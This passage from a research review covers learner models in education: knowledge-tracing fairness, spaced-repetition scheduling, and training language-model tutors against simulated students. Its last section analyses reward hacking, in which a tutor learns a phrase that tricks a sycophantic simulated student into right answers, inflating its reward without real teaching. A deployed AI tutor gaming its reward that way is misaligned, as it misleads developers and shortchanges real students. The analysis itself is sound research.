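|---|---|---|---|---|
| fitted to fast learners | 64% | 289 | 97% | 121 |
| fitted to both groups together | 95% | 467 | nearly 100% | 170 |
| estimates each student's rate | 97% | 493 | 97% | 120 |

The last model chose between the two true rates, which made its task easier. For learners whose rate fell between those two, it successfully taught 99% of students when there was one skill, but 94% of the skills when there were 20. Perhaps the additional answers led it to assign too high a probability to one of the two rates, though neither was right for these learners.

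Lessons chosen using a model can also teach one group much more than another, even when the model predicts both groups' answers equally well. Tschiatschek and colleagues give an example in which a standard measure of predictive accuracy was 0.67 for both groups, but one group learned 29% of the skills and the other 75%.

Real data show a milder version of the problem. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues analyzed 8,549 students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia. In the first of two school years, the model predicted 71% success for the weaker readers, who achieved 69%, and 75% for the others, who achieved 78%. These small errors would tend to give weaker readers too little practice and the others too much. The model also predicted lower success for weaker readers on 36 of the 50 most common skills. That alone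 doesn't show unfairness, since weaker readers did answer fewer questions correctly.

Raising the mastery threshold can help slow learners, but it also gives fast learners practice they don't need. When Tschiatschek and colleagues raised the threshold for the fast learners' model from 95% to 99.8%, slow learners mastered 95% of the skills, but fast learners had to answer about 175 questions instead of 121. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied 12 thresholds to records from four real datasets. Stricter thresholds didn't reliably narrow the gap in later performance between students with strong and weak records. In some cases the gap seemed to shrink partly because fewer students with weak records advanced. Students with the strongest records were up to 3.26 times as likely to advance as those with the weakest.

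A threshold also means different things in different models. In one dataset, a threshold of 0.8 would have let students advance in 89% of cases with Bayesian knowledge tracing, but in only 11% with a neural network that predicts the next answer. Meng and colleagues used existing records, so they could determine which students would have advanced under each rule but not how much they would have learned.

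### Trials with real students

Schools can also vary the amount of help by need. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) evaluated a policy that provided one human tutor for every four students receiving proactive support and one for every ten receiving reactive support. Lower-performing students' academic growth improved 75% more with proactive support than with reactive support.

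The most direct test of a common sequence is a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned students to either a fixed easy-to-hard sequence of problems or a program that chose the difficulty of each problem for each student. Both groups had the same lectures and the same AI chatbot. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The researchers' analysis suggests that greater engagement accounted for the gain, so a better match between problems and knowledge may not be the only cause. The trial did not include an intermediate option, such as three or four sequences for groups of similar students, which might have achieved much of the gain.

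## Review schedules optimized against models of memory

A student who learns a word on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday, so the teacher has to show it again. The teacher now chooses when to repeat an example rather than which example to show. According to *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning*, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found in 1885 that 38 repetitions spread over three days worked as well as 68 repetitions without breaks. A review wastes time if the student still knows the word well, but waiting too long lets the student forget it. To time reviews well, a scheduling program needs a learner model that predicts forgetting.

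### Estimating a half-life

The simplest such model gives each item a half-life h, the time after which the chance of recalling it falls to one half. If t is the time since the last review, then

recall = 2^(−t/h)

A word with a half-life of 10 days has a 93% chance of recall after one day, 50% after 10 days and 25% after 20.

Nobody can observe a half-life directly, so a program has to estimate it from the student's record. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, did this for the language app Duolingo with a method they called half-life regression:

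h = 2^(a × right answers + b × wrong answers + other terms)

Each right answer multiplies the half-life by a fixed factor, and the program fits the weights a and b to past data. The other terms include a separate weight for each word, because some words are harder than others.

Two older schedules are special cases whose weights their inventors picked by hand. In the Leitner system, flashcards move between boxes that the student reviews every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days. A right answer moves a card up one box and a wrong answer moves it down one, so a is 1 and b is −1. Paul Pimsleur's recorded language courses repeat each word at fixed intervals, each about five times the last, from five seconds to two years, regardless of the student's answers.

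Settles and Meeder tested the fitted model on 12.9 million practice records. Its predictions of recall were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the Leitner system and 17.5 for a program that always predicted the overall average. But given one word a student had remembered and one the student had forgotten, the model predicted higher recall for the remembered word only 54% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

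The formula also counts answers regardless of when they were given. Four right answers in four minutes raise the half-life as much as four spread over a month, so the model leaves out the spacing effect that Ebbinghaus found.

### Two shapes of forgetting

In a half-life model, memory loses the same fraction of what is left in every period. Many psychologists prefer a power law, in which that fraction shrinks over time. The table compares a half-life of 10 days with the power-law curve 1/(1 + t/10), which also reaches 50% after 10 days.

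| Days since review | Half-life model | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 13% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9% |

The two curves are almost the same over the first 10 days, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from short intervals. They differ greatly at long intervals, which are the most useful ones for a scheduler.

Average recall across a deck of cards can also follow something close to a power law when every card in it has a half-life. Suppose half the cards have a half-life of 1 day and the other half 30 days. Average recall falls to 74% after a day and 46% after five days, but is still 25% after 30 days, because by then nearly all the cards still remembered are 30-day cards. A right answer after a longer delay is therefore stronger evidence that a card is durable. If a program can't tell the two kinds of card apart beforehand, a right answer after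 one day makes it 66% likely that the card has the 30-day half-life, while a right answer after five days makes it 97% likely.

### When to review a single item

A common rule, according to a survey in *DAS3H* (2019), is to review the item whose memory strength is closest to a fixed value. For a target recall of R, the half-life model gives a wait of

t = h × log₂(1/R)

With a half-life of 10 days and a recall target of 90%, the wait before the next review is 1.5 days. If every right answer doubles the half-life, the following waits are 3, 6 and 12 days. This rule therefore produces a simple expanding schedule for a student who never makes a mistake.

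Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, tried to derive the timing from an explicit objective instead of a chosen threshold. Their learner pays a running cost with two parts:

½ × (1 − recall)² + ½ × q × (review rate)²

The first part penalizes forgetting and the second penalizes frequent reviews, with q setting the balance. They arrive at a rule they call MEMORIZE:

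review rate = (1 − recall) / √q

The program picks the time of each review at random, at a rate that rises as predicted recall falls. If q is 1 and time is in days, the rate is 0.1 a day for an item at 90% recall and 0.5 a day for one at 50%. An item with a half-life of 10 days has a 50% chance of being reviewed within 4.7 days, and one with a half-life of 40 days has the same chance within 9.2 days. The median wait roughly doubles when the half-life quadruples, whereas it would quadruple under a rule that reviews items when predicted recall falls to a fixed threshold.

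MEMORIZE can't be the exact optimum for this objective, though, if slower forgetting has any value. In its memory model, a right answer slows forgetting by a fixed percentage however soon it comes. A second review straight after the first would almost certainly succeed and make the memory last longer, so the best review rate at that moment should be above zero, but the formula sets it to zero. The derivation includes a penalty at the end of the study period, but this would justify the formula only if it cancelled out the benefit of slower forgetting. In practice the error may be harmless or even helpful. The rule probably suits people better than it suits the modeled learner, since Tabibian and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that an immediate review does little for long-term memory.

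### Many items and limited time

A student with a thousand words to learn can't review each one at its ideal moment. *Unbounded Human Learning* (Reddy, Labutov and colleagues, 2016) treats the Leitner boxes as a network of queues that share the student's limited time. Its program sets how often to introduce a new card and how often to review each box, so that as many cards as possible leave the last box. In the best solution, the student spends more time on the lower boxes and waits longer between reviews as a card moves up.

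The model mainly predicts a limit on how quickly new material can be introduced. In the experiment, people saw a card about every 5.3 seconds. A new word takes one card to introduce and at least five right answers to clear five boxes, so even someone with a perfect memory could master only about 28 words in 15 minutes. Forgetting lowers the limit, and if new words arrive faster than the limit allows, cards pile up in the first box, the student returns to each one too late to remember it, and the number of mastered words falls sharply.

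Reddy and colleagues had 331 people on Mechanical Turk study Japanese words or American Sign Language for 15 minutes, with new items arriving at different rates for different groups. As the rate increased, the number of items mastered rose and then fell sharply, much as the model predicted. All the groups used the same pattern of reviews, so the experiment supports limiting the rate of new items but can't show that the optimized review pattern is better than another.

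Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, let the program choose every card to maximize average recall over all items and all moments in the session. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so at each step the program greedily shows the card that would add the most expected recall over the remaining time.

The greedy program does not always show the card with the lowest recall. Suppose ten steps remain. One card has a recall of 10% and a half-life of one step, and another has a recall of 40% and a half-life of ten steps. If a review restores recall to 100% and leaves the half-life unchanged, reviewing the first card adds only 0.9 to its recall summed over the ten steps, because the student will soon forget it again. Reviewing the second adds 4.2, so the program shows the second card. If time is short, it may neglect a very hard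 item altogether.

Hunziker and colleagues tested the program in 25-minute sessions with 15 items and 40 cards. Eighty people learned German words and 320 learned to recognize animal species. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from a quiz before the session to one straight after it.

| Schedule | German words | Animal species |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.2 | 47.5 |
| Lowest predicted recall first | 48.7 | 41.1 |
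| Fixed rotation | 46.2 | 39.0 |
| Random | 46.7 | 25.1 |

The greedy program did best in both tasks, and for animals its advantage came mostly from rare species. The statistics overstate the certainty of these results because they count each pairing of a person with a word as a separate observation. The German task had 20 people per schedule but counted 300 data points for each, and even then the lead over the second schedule could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

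### The shortest path to a durable memory

In 2022 Ye and colleagues set a different goal, which was to reach a durable memory with the fewest reviews. Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, describes their method. Each card has a half-life and a difficulty, and each review moves it to a new state that depends on the wait and on whether the student remembers. This makes scheduling a shortest-path problem in which chance decides some of the turns. Leaving difficulty aside, let V(h) be the expected number of reviews that a card with half-life h still needs. Then

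V(h) = the smallest value, over all waits t, of 1 + p × V(h after success) + (1 − p) × V(h after failure)

Here p is the chance of recall after the wait t, and V is zero once the card reaches the target half-life. The program solves this for every state using a grid of possible values.

Suppose a card can reach the target through two right answers after short waits or one right answer after a long wait, and a wrong answer leaves it where it was. If the student succeeds 95% of the time after a short wait, the short route takes 2/0.95, or about 2.1 reviews on average. If the student succeeds 60% of the time after the long wait, that route takes 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The long wait therefore needs fewer reviews, even though the student fails more often. If the success rate after the long wait were only 40%, that route would take 2.5 reviews, and the short waits would be better.

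This work led to FSRS, an open-source scheduler that the flashcard app Anki adopted in November 2023. Users normally choose a desired level of recall, and FSRS schedules each card for the day when predicted recall falls to that level. FSRS has changed a good deal since then. Version 6 fits the shape of the forgetting curve to each user. Version 7, the current one, combines two power-law curves, can predict recall within the same day, and has about 35 adjustable parameters.

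### Better predictions and better schedules

The Open Spaced Repetition project, which develops FSRS, also runs the *SRS benchmark*. It tests memory models on about 350 million reviews by 9,999 Anki users, and the models always predict later reviews from earlier ones. The score in the table is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Log loss | Considers time since last review |
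|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV, a large neural network | 2.8 million | 0.319 | yes |
| Moving average of recent answers | 0 | 0.337 | no |
| FSRS-7, fitted to each user | 35 | 0.344 | yes |
| FSRS-7, default settings | 0 | 0.363 | yes |
| User's overall average | 0 | 0.395 | no |
| Half-life regression | 3 | 0.469 | yes |

Half-life regression predicts worse than a constant guess, though this version lacks the word features it had at Duolingo. The moving average predicts better than FSRS-7, except when the test includes repeated reviews on the same day. But it can't be used to schedule reviews, because it gives a card the same chance of recall tomorrow as in a year.

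Schill explains why prediction scores are weak evidence about schedules. An existing scheduler chose nearly all the intervals in the data, so they cover only a narrow band. A new scheduler searches outside that band, where the data can't show which model is right. FSRS-7 has needed extra penalties to prevent some of the resulting schedules, including strings of extremely short intervals for users who want very high recall and huge jumps in interval length for users who accept low recall. Schill proposes a simpler model in which every term has a justification besides fitting the data. His own has seven weights and a log loss of 0.328, compared with 0.324 for FSRS-7 on the same test. But a simple model won't necessarily extrapolate well.

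Developers also disagree about how to score predictions, though none of their scores measure how much anyone learned. SuperMemo, a company that has sold scheduling software for decades, rejects log loss and prefers its own measure. In *fsrs vs sm17*, the FSRS project replied with a program that scores well on that measure by exploiting how it works.

### Randomized trials

Lindsey, Shroyer, Pashler and Mozer published the best-known classroom trial in 2014. Middle-school students in a semester-long Spanish course used software that divided the material among three review methods: massed study, a spaced schedule that was the same for everyone, and personalized reviews chosen with DASH, a model that combines an item's difficulty, the student's ability and the history of practice. Each method took the same amount of time. On a cumulative exam after the end of the semester, personalized review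 improved retention by 16.5% over massed study and by 10.0% over the uniform schedule. Every student experienced all three methods, so differences between students can't explain the result. The comparison with the uniform schedule is more important because it separates the benefit of a learner model from the benefit of spacing.

Duolingo's two tests were far larger but measured how much students used the app rather than what they recalled. In the first, Settles and Meeder randomly assigned almost a million students to either half-life regression or the Leitner system for six weeks. The share of students who came back to practice the next day was 7.3% lower with half-life regression, and overall activity didn't reliably differ. Fewer students may have come back to practice because the app no longer asked them to review words they knew, but the test can't confirm this without a measure of recall.

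In the second test, 3.3 million students used half-life regression either with or without separate weights for individual words. Removing these weights raised the share of students returning for any activity by 12%. This figure compares two versions of half-life regression, though people often quote it as the benefit of the method itself. Students had complained that some words seemed to fade however often they practiced them, and the cause turned out to be extreme word weights. Comparing the two versions' accuracy on past data had not revealed this problem, because both predicted recall with an average error of 12.8 points.

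Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize*, tested an algorithm related to MEMORIZE on people in Germany studying for the written driving test. The program selected the questions whenever a learner chose to study. In one group, it first showed any questions the learner hadn't yet seen, then favored those its model predicted the learner was most likely to have forgotten. The other groups got questions either in rotation, starting with the easiest, or at random.

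| Questions chosen by | Learners assigned | Learners analyzed | Share analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory model | 10,151 | 1,564 | 15% |
| Rotation, easiest first | 34,029 | 7,582 | 22% |
| Random choice | 13,600 | 2,335 | 17% |

Among the learners analyzed, the typical forgetting rate with the memory model was 48% lower than with random questions and 40% lower than with the rotation. A 40% lower rate makes the half-life about 67% longer, close to the 69% in the paper's summary.

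The analysis leaves out everyone who used the app for less than two days, and learners in the memory-model group were more likely to quit in that time. Despite the random assignment, those who stayed in that group may therefore have been more determined than the learners in the other groups. A fairer comparison would count everyone assigned to each group.

The trial also had no common exam. Instead, Upadhyay and colleagues calculated each forgetting rate from the learner's last answers and the gap before them, assuming that memory has a half-life. If forgetting follows a power law, this method makes memory look stronger after longer gaps. On the power-law curve in the earlier table, recall of 50% after 10 days implies a half-life of 10 days, while recall of 25% after 30 days implies 15, although the memory is the same. A schedule that leaves longer final gaps would therefore look better than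 it is. The researchers matched learners on the number of reviews and the length of study, but this may not fully remove the problem.

Smaller experiments also favor model-based schedules. In *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, Eglington and Pavlik (2020) scheduled practice by comparing the benefit of each review with the time it takes. A difficult review that adds 1.5 days to a memory's half-life but takes 10 seconds is a worse use of time than an easy one that adds 1 day in 5 seconds. People in their experiment recalled up to 40% more items with this method.

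### What people's own habits can show

Tabibian and colleagues tested MEMORIZE on two weeks of Duolingo data, without assigning anyone to use it. People often ignore the app's recommended review times, so some reviewed a word on a schedule that happened to resemble MEMORIZE, while others came closer to a constant rate or a threshold rule. The reviews that resembled MEMORIZE had lower forgetting rates. In a further analysis of 322 frequent users, the same person tended to forget less on words where their timing was closer to MEMORIZE.

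The comparison within each person rules out the explanation that better students have better habits, but it leaves others open. People may review a word at a particular time because they have noticed that they are forgetting it or have just met it elsewhere. The study also measured forgetting in the way that favors long gaps, and Tabibian and colleagues found that a power law fitted the Duolingo data better. Their result was a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence that the schedule caused better memory.

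Research on medical students has a similar weakness. *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* notes that the evidence includes observational studies of students who chose to use such tools. Students who keep up daily flashcards for months probably differ from their classmates in other ways.

### When the half-life is wrong

A scheduler that misjudges the half-life brings items back at the wrong time. If memory follows the half-life model, the student's actual recall at the review is

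actual recall = target recall ^ (assumed half-life / true half-life)

| Target recall | True half-life is half the assumed one | Model is correct | True half-life is twice the assumed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 71% |

When the true half-life is half the assumed one, a schedule that aims for 90% recall still achieves 81%, while one that aims for 50% achieves only 25%. A high target protects the student from this mistake, but for the same half-life, aiming for 90% takes 6.6 times as many reviews as aiming for 50%. When the true half-life is twice the assumed one, the error does less damage to memory, but the student does twice as many reviews as the target requires.

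A high target also makes the mistake harder to notice. Over ten reviews, a tutor that aims at 90% expects one wrong answer and gets about two, which could easily be bad luck. One that aims at 50% expects five and gets seven or eight. With enough reviews the tutor can correct the error without knowing its cause, by multiplying every interval by

log(target recall) / log(actual recall)

For a target of 90% and an actual recall of 81%, the result is 0.5, so the tutor should halve the intervals. This fixes an error that all the words share. It doesn't help if the model overestimates recall for some words and underestimates it for others.

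The schedules differ in how much they learn from an answer.

| Schedule | What an answer changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pimsleur's recordings | nothing | every interval |
| Leitner boxes | the card's next interval | doubling and halving |
| Queue model | the card's box | how often each box comes up |
| Half-life regression | the item's half-life | the weights, until someone refits them |
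| MEMORIZE | the item's forgetting rate | how much each answer changes it |
| FSRS with regular refitting | the card's state and the user's weights | the form of the equations |

The Leitner system corrects itself toward a recall of about 50%, a target nobody chose. If a card's true half-life stayed the same, the card would move up and down around the interval at which right and wrong answers are equally likely. In Duolingo's first model, the word weights could override the student's answers. The weight for the German word "war" ("was") was −1.10, which cut its estimated half-life by more than half for every student, whatever their record.

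Refitting FSRS to each user reduces its average calibration error in the benchmark from about 9 percentage points to 6.6. This improvement is useful, but the remaining error is not much smaller than the nine-point gap between 90% and 81%.

A designer with no data on the learner can also choose cautious settings in advance. Before their German experiment, Hunziker and colleagues tried several sets of memory parameters on simulated learners with different mixtures of easy and hard words. They picked one set that did well across the mixtures and used it for every word and person, so the program's advantage in that experiment didn't depend on an accurate model of each learner.

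### What a forgetting curve leaves out

Most of these models treat items as independent, but reviewing one word can refresh another. Someone who practices *Apfelsaft* (apple juice) also gets some practice with *Apfel*. A scheduler that ignores this will schedule related words too often. *KARL* (2024) compared FSRS with a scheduler that considers the content of the cards. Each person used both schedulers, with a different set of 20 cards for each, and reviewed ten cards a day for five days. Accuracy on the final test was similar, but people answered faster after using the content-aware scheduler.

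A student learning to multiply fractions shouldn't practice on the same fractions each time, because they could remember that the answer was 3/8 without knowing how to get it. *DAS3H* therefore models memory of a skill that many problems share. But a model of recall doesn't measure whether a student understands why the method works. A learner driver, for example, could remember the right answer to every question about stopping distances and still follow the car in front too closely.

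The models also assume that the student keeps studying. Suppose 30% of students quit under one schedule and the rest remember 60% of the words, while under another only 10% quit and the rest remember 50%. If those who quit remember nothing, average recall among everyone who started is 42% under the first schedule and 45% under the second. The early departures in the driving trial and the changes in activity at Duolingo show that schedules can affect whether people keep studying, yet none of the objectives here includes a term for it.

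### Are optimized schedules better than simple expanding ones?

The trials give fairly good evidence that spaced schedules based on a memory model beat massed study, random review and fixed rotation, but they don't show that these schedules clearly beat sensible expanding intervals. The Spanish course comes closest, with a 10% advantage over a uniform spaced schedule. Duolingo compared its model with the Leitner system, but only on whether students came back. The driving trial had no expanding schedule, and Upadhyay and colleagues say that stronger comparisons are needed. Schill writes that the field generally lacks live tests between leading algorithms.

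The difference is also probably modest for many items, because a threshold rule produces expanding intervals by itself as long as the student keeps answering correctly. The two schedules then differ mainly in how fast the intervals grow and what happens after a mistake. A learner model helps most when items vary widely in difficulty, when time is too short to review everything, or when students forget at very different rates. For someone learning a few hundred similar words with plenty of time, doubling the interval after each right answer and shortening it after each wrong one may work nearly as well.

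## Training AI tutors against a simulated student

A review scheduler's learner model only has to predict whether a student will recall an item, but a tutor that holds conversations needs one that predicts how a student will respond to explanations, hints and questions. Some developers use a simulated student for this, usually a language model playing a learner. The tutor, also a language model, teaches the simulated student many times. The developers reward the tutor when the simulated student's answers improve, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely.

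This is machine teaching in which the tutor's messages are the lesson D and the simulated student is the learner model A. Training searches for a tutor whose lessons minimize Risk(A(D)). The developers don't need an equation for A because they can run the simulator, reset it and try another lesson.

In 2023 Saha and colleagues had one language model teach a weaker one. The teacher could explain only a limited number of answers, so it estimated how much each explanation would help the student and gave the ones with the largest estimated gains. The student did not need to resemble a person, because the goal was to teach a language model.

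*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, describes later work. In 2025, one group rewarded a tutor partly for raising a student model's predicted chance of answering the next question correctly. Another trained a tutor in whole simulated conversations and found that a stronger reward for solved problems led it to give away more solutions. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor to teach by asking questions. Its simulator models what the student understands separately from how the student decides to respond.

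### From simulated gains to real ones

The case for a tutor trained this way runs as follows:

1. The tutor produces large gains in the simulated student.
2. The simulated student responds to teaching as real students do, even to the unusual lessons that optimization finds.
3. So the tutor will produce large gains in real students.

Developers can check the first premise by running the simulation. The second is much harder to check, because a simulator could match every answer in a set of recorded lessons and still be wrong about lessons that aren't in the records. Training moves the tutor toward the lessons that score highest, which may be very different from the recorded ones.

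The theorems of Devidze and colleagues suggest that moderate errors about what students already believe may do little harm, but a simulated student that learns too fast can leave real students with too little teaching.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose developers try many versions of a tutor and keep the one with the largest simulated gain. Each version's simulated gain is its true gain plus an error. If true gains and errors are independent and normally distributed, then on average

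true lead = simulated lead × s² / (s² + e²)

If the true gains of the tutor versions and the errors in their simulated gains have the same standard deviation, half of the winner's simulated lead over the average version is real. A version that beats the average by 4 points in the simulation should beat it by about 2 with real students.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. The highest-scoring version probably has a good true value, but error has probably also raised its score. The table gives average leads when s and e are both 1 point.

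| Versions tried | Winner's simulated lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Trying more versions still finds a better tutor, but it also widens the gap between the promised gain and the real one.

More than half of the lead is real if tutors truly differ a lot. When true gains are three times as spread out as the errors, 90% of the lead is real. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. An error that affects all versions equally, such as the simulated student gaining 5 points too many from every tutor, doesn't change the leads. A simulator can even understate a lead if it answers nearly everything correctly whoever teaches it, because a good tutor then can't raise its score much.

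The true lead can also be far less than half the simulated one. Suppose 1% of versions use a phrase that makes the simulator produce the right answer, which adds 10 points to the simulated gain and nothing to the true one. Among ten versions, the chance that any uses the phrase is only about 10%. Among 1,000, about ten will use it, and one of those ten will almost certainly have the highest simulated gain. Its simulated lead over the average version is then about 12 points, and its true lead is about 1. If the phrase also wastes real students' time, the selected version may be worse than average. This is more likely with training than with picking from a list, because each time the tutor happens to use such a phrase, the reward makes it use the phrase more often.

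Running more simulated lessons averages out chance differences between conversations, but it doesn't fix this, because a simulator that is wrong about a kind of lesson will be wrong about it every time.

### A student who accepts any correction

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) reports a weakness that a tutor could exploit in this way. The researchers asked seven language models to play a student whose particular misconception had led to a wrong answer. Each model then received feedback that addressed the misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or a message saying only that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often two of the models switched to the right answer on arithmetic problems.

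| Model | Right misconception | Different misconception | "Wrong answer" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The larger model barely responded to the content of the feedback. It apparently dropped the misconception at the first sign of a correction and solved the problem itself. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally worse at playing the student.

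Suppose a tutor needs one turn to diagnose a misconception and another to address it. With the larger model as the student, 100 turns of this approach produce 48 corrected answers, while 100 turns of "that's wrong, try again" produce 93. Training would teach the tutor to stop diagnosing. But a real student might correct 70% of answers after feedback on the right misconception and only 20% after being told to try again. For this student, 100 turns would produce 35 corrected answers with diagnosis and 20 without it, so the simulator ranks the two approaches in the wrong order.

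The figures for the real student are invented, and Do and colleagues don't report real ones. They required a faithful simulated student to change its answer only when the feedback fits its mistake, but some real students find their own mistake once they know they've made one.

Simulators can also be wrong about what students like. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that language models rate very detailed feedback full of symbols higher than real learners do. A tutor trained for high ratings from such a model would probably give more feedback in that style.

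### Errors and forgetting

Language models often answer too accurately to simulate a student convincingly. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated Norwegian fifth graders with real ones on a reading test. The real pupils got 68.7% of answers right on average, while the basic simulators got nearly all of them right. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the leading models did.

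A simulated student needs to make the same mistakes as real students, not just as many, because the tutor practices on those mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 online math conversations between human tutors and middle-school students. At each turn, a simulator saw the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2% of the time. Small models trained on the real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when it was given a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation.

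The highest possible score is unknown, since a student might make a different mistake on another day. But the simulators also missed simpler things. Prompted models asked for information too often and wrote polished sentences where a real student would write "yes".

Language models also differ from people in memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about seven digits in order, while the models repeated 20 without a mistake, even when prompted to act like a person. A model's scores were closer to people's when it had to answer from four short notes.

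For teaching, it matters more whether a simulator responds to the things that help people remember. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) had 201 adults listen to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon. Restating each fact in different words raised the share of questions they answered correctly by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points. Both changes had almost no effect on prompted models, so training a tutor with them would not reward it for repeating anything.

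Some simulators with limited memory reproduced the size of both effects, but none matched people on which questions were hard. People often accepted false statements that sounded plausible, whereas most of the models failed to retain true ones. A tutor could therefore learn from these simulators that repetition helps, but not which facts students are likely to confuse.

### StudentSim

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, aims to solve these problems by training a small language model on learner records in two stages. The first stage pools the records of many students, so that the model learns common mistakes and how to respond to guidance. The second continues training on one student's records, which produces a separate simulator for each student.

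The tests covered chess games, essays by learners of English, and mathematics problems. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the simulator matches what the student did without help. Another, on the same scale, measures how often the simulator corrects a wrong answer after guidance.

| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulator predicts | the player's next move | rate and types of error in an essay | which of four answers the student gave |
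| Students and records in the first stage | 100 and 100,000 | 200 and 7,800 | 200 and 23,400 |
| Individual simulators, records for each | 30, with 1,000 | 15, with 73 | 15, with 153 |
| Match with the student, StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Match with the student, prompted GPT-5.4 | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Corrected after guidance, StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |
| Corrected after guidance, prompted GPT-5.4 | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |

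StudentSim did better on every measure, but in predicting chess moves, where its lead was large, it had a list of likely moves that GPT-5.4 didn't get. The list came from Maia2, a program that predicts how people of a given strength play. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so StudentSim's own contribution looks closer to six percentage points. In mathematics, its lead in matching students' answers is under three points on 990 answers, which could be chance.

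The score for guidance is a bigger problem for the argument. It measures how often the simulator reaches the right answer, not how often it does what the student would have done. A simulated student who accepted every hint would score a perfect 1, although real students often miss the point of a hint. Yang and colleagues had little choice in chess and mathematics, because the students in those records never received guidance, and language models wrote it afterwards. Yang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a tutor needs to know whether its guidance leads to the intended answer. That is a reasonable goal for a training signal, but the score doesn't show whether real students would follow the guidance.

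They then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, with a chess engine scoring how much the simulated player's move improved after the tutor's advice. Eight competitive players rated this tutor against two others, producing 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | Responses without a misleading error | Quality of guidance, 1 to 5 | Personalization, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training with a simulator | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
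| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on every measure, but its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One favored teaching by questions, and the other penalized false statements about the board. The raters judged personalization for a student who prefers to learn through questions, so both large gains were in qualities that these parts rewarded directly. Yang and colleagues reply that both parts use StudentSim's internal representations, which a closed model doesn't expose. This is a practical advantage of StudentSim, but the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from a more realistic student. It also measured only ratings of the advice and didn't test whether anyone got better at chess.

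### What the theory suggests doing about it

One remedy is to score each tutor with several simulators, as in Doroudi's robust evaluation matrix. If half of a tutor's lead is real when measured with one simulator, averaging k simulators with independent errors of the same size raises the real share to k/(k + 1), which is two thirds with two simulators and four fifths with four. But if half of the error variance is common to all the simulators, the real share can't exceed two thirds however many there are. All seven models that Do and colleagues tested accepted corrections too readily, so adding more prompted language models may bring little independent evidence. Adding a different kind of simulator, such as one built from explicit rules, would probably help more. The classroom evidence is discouraging so far. Doroudi's fractions tutor did well under several models, but students scored no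 better with it than with the baseline.

A tutor can also rely less on the simulator by checking the real student's progress and continuing until the answers are good enough. Chung and colleagues' trial in Taipei supports this only indirectly, because it tested adaptive difficulty and not a stopping rule. Language-model tutors don't always use what they observe. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which these tutors responded only weakly to student errors that should have changed the teaching. They also cite evidence that immediate success doesn't always lead to lasting learning. A tutor that stops at the first right answer may therefore stop too early. It would do better to check that the student can still answer correctly without help after a delay.

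Redundancy in lessons protects against a simulated student that misreads and forgets less than real students do. Telle and colleagues argue that learners who make more mistakes in checking need larger teaching sets for the same chance of success. Adults remembered more after hearing each fact restated, which gives this some support in people, though the restatements replaced filler sentences and the test came straight after the passage.

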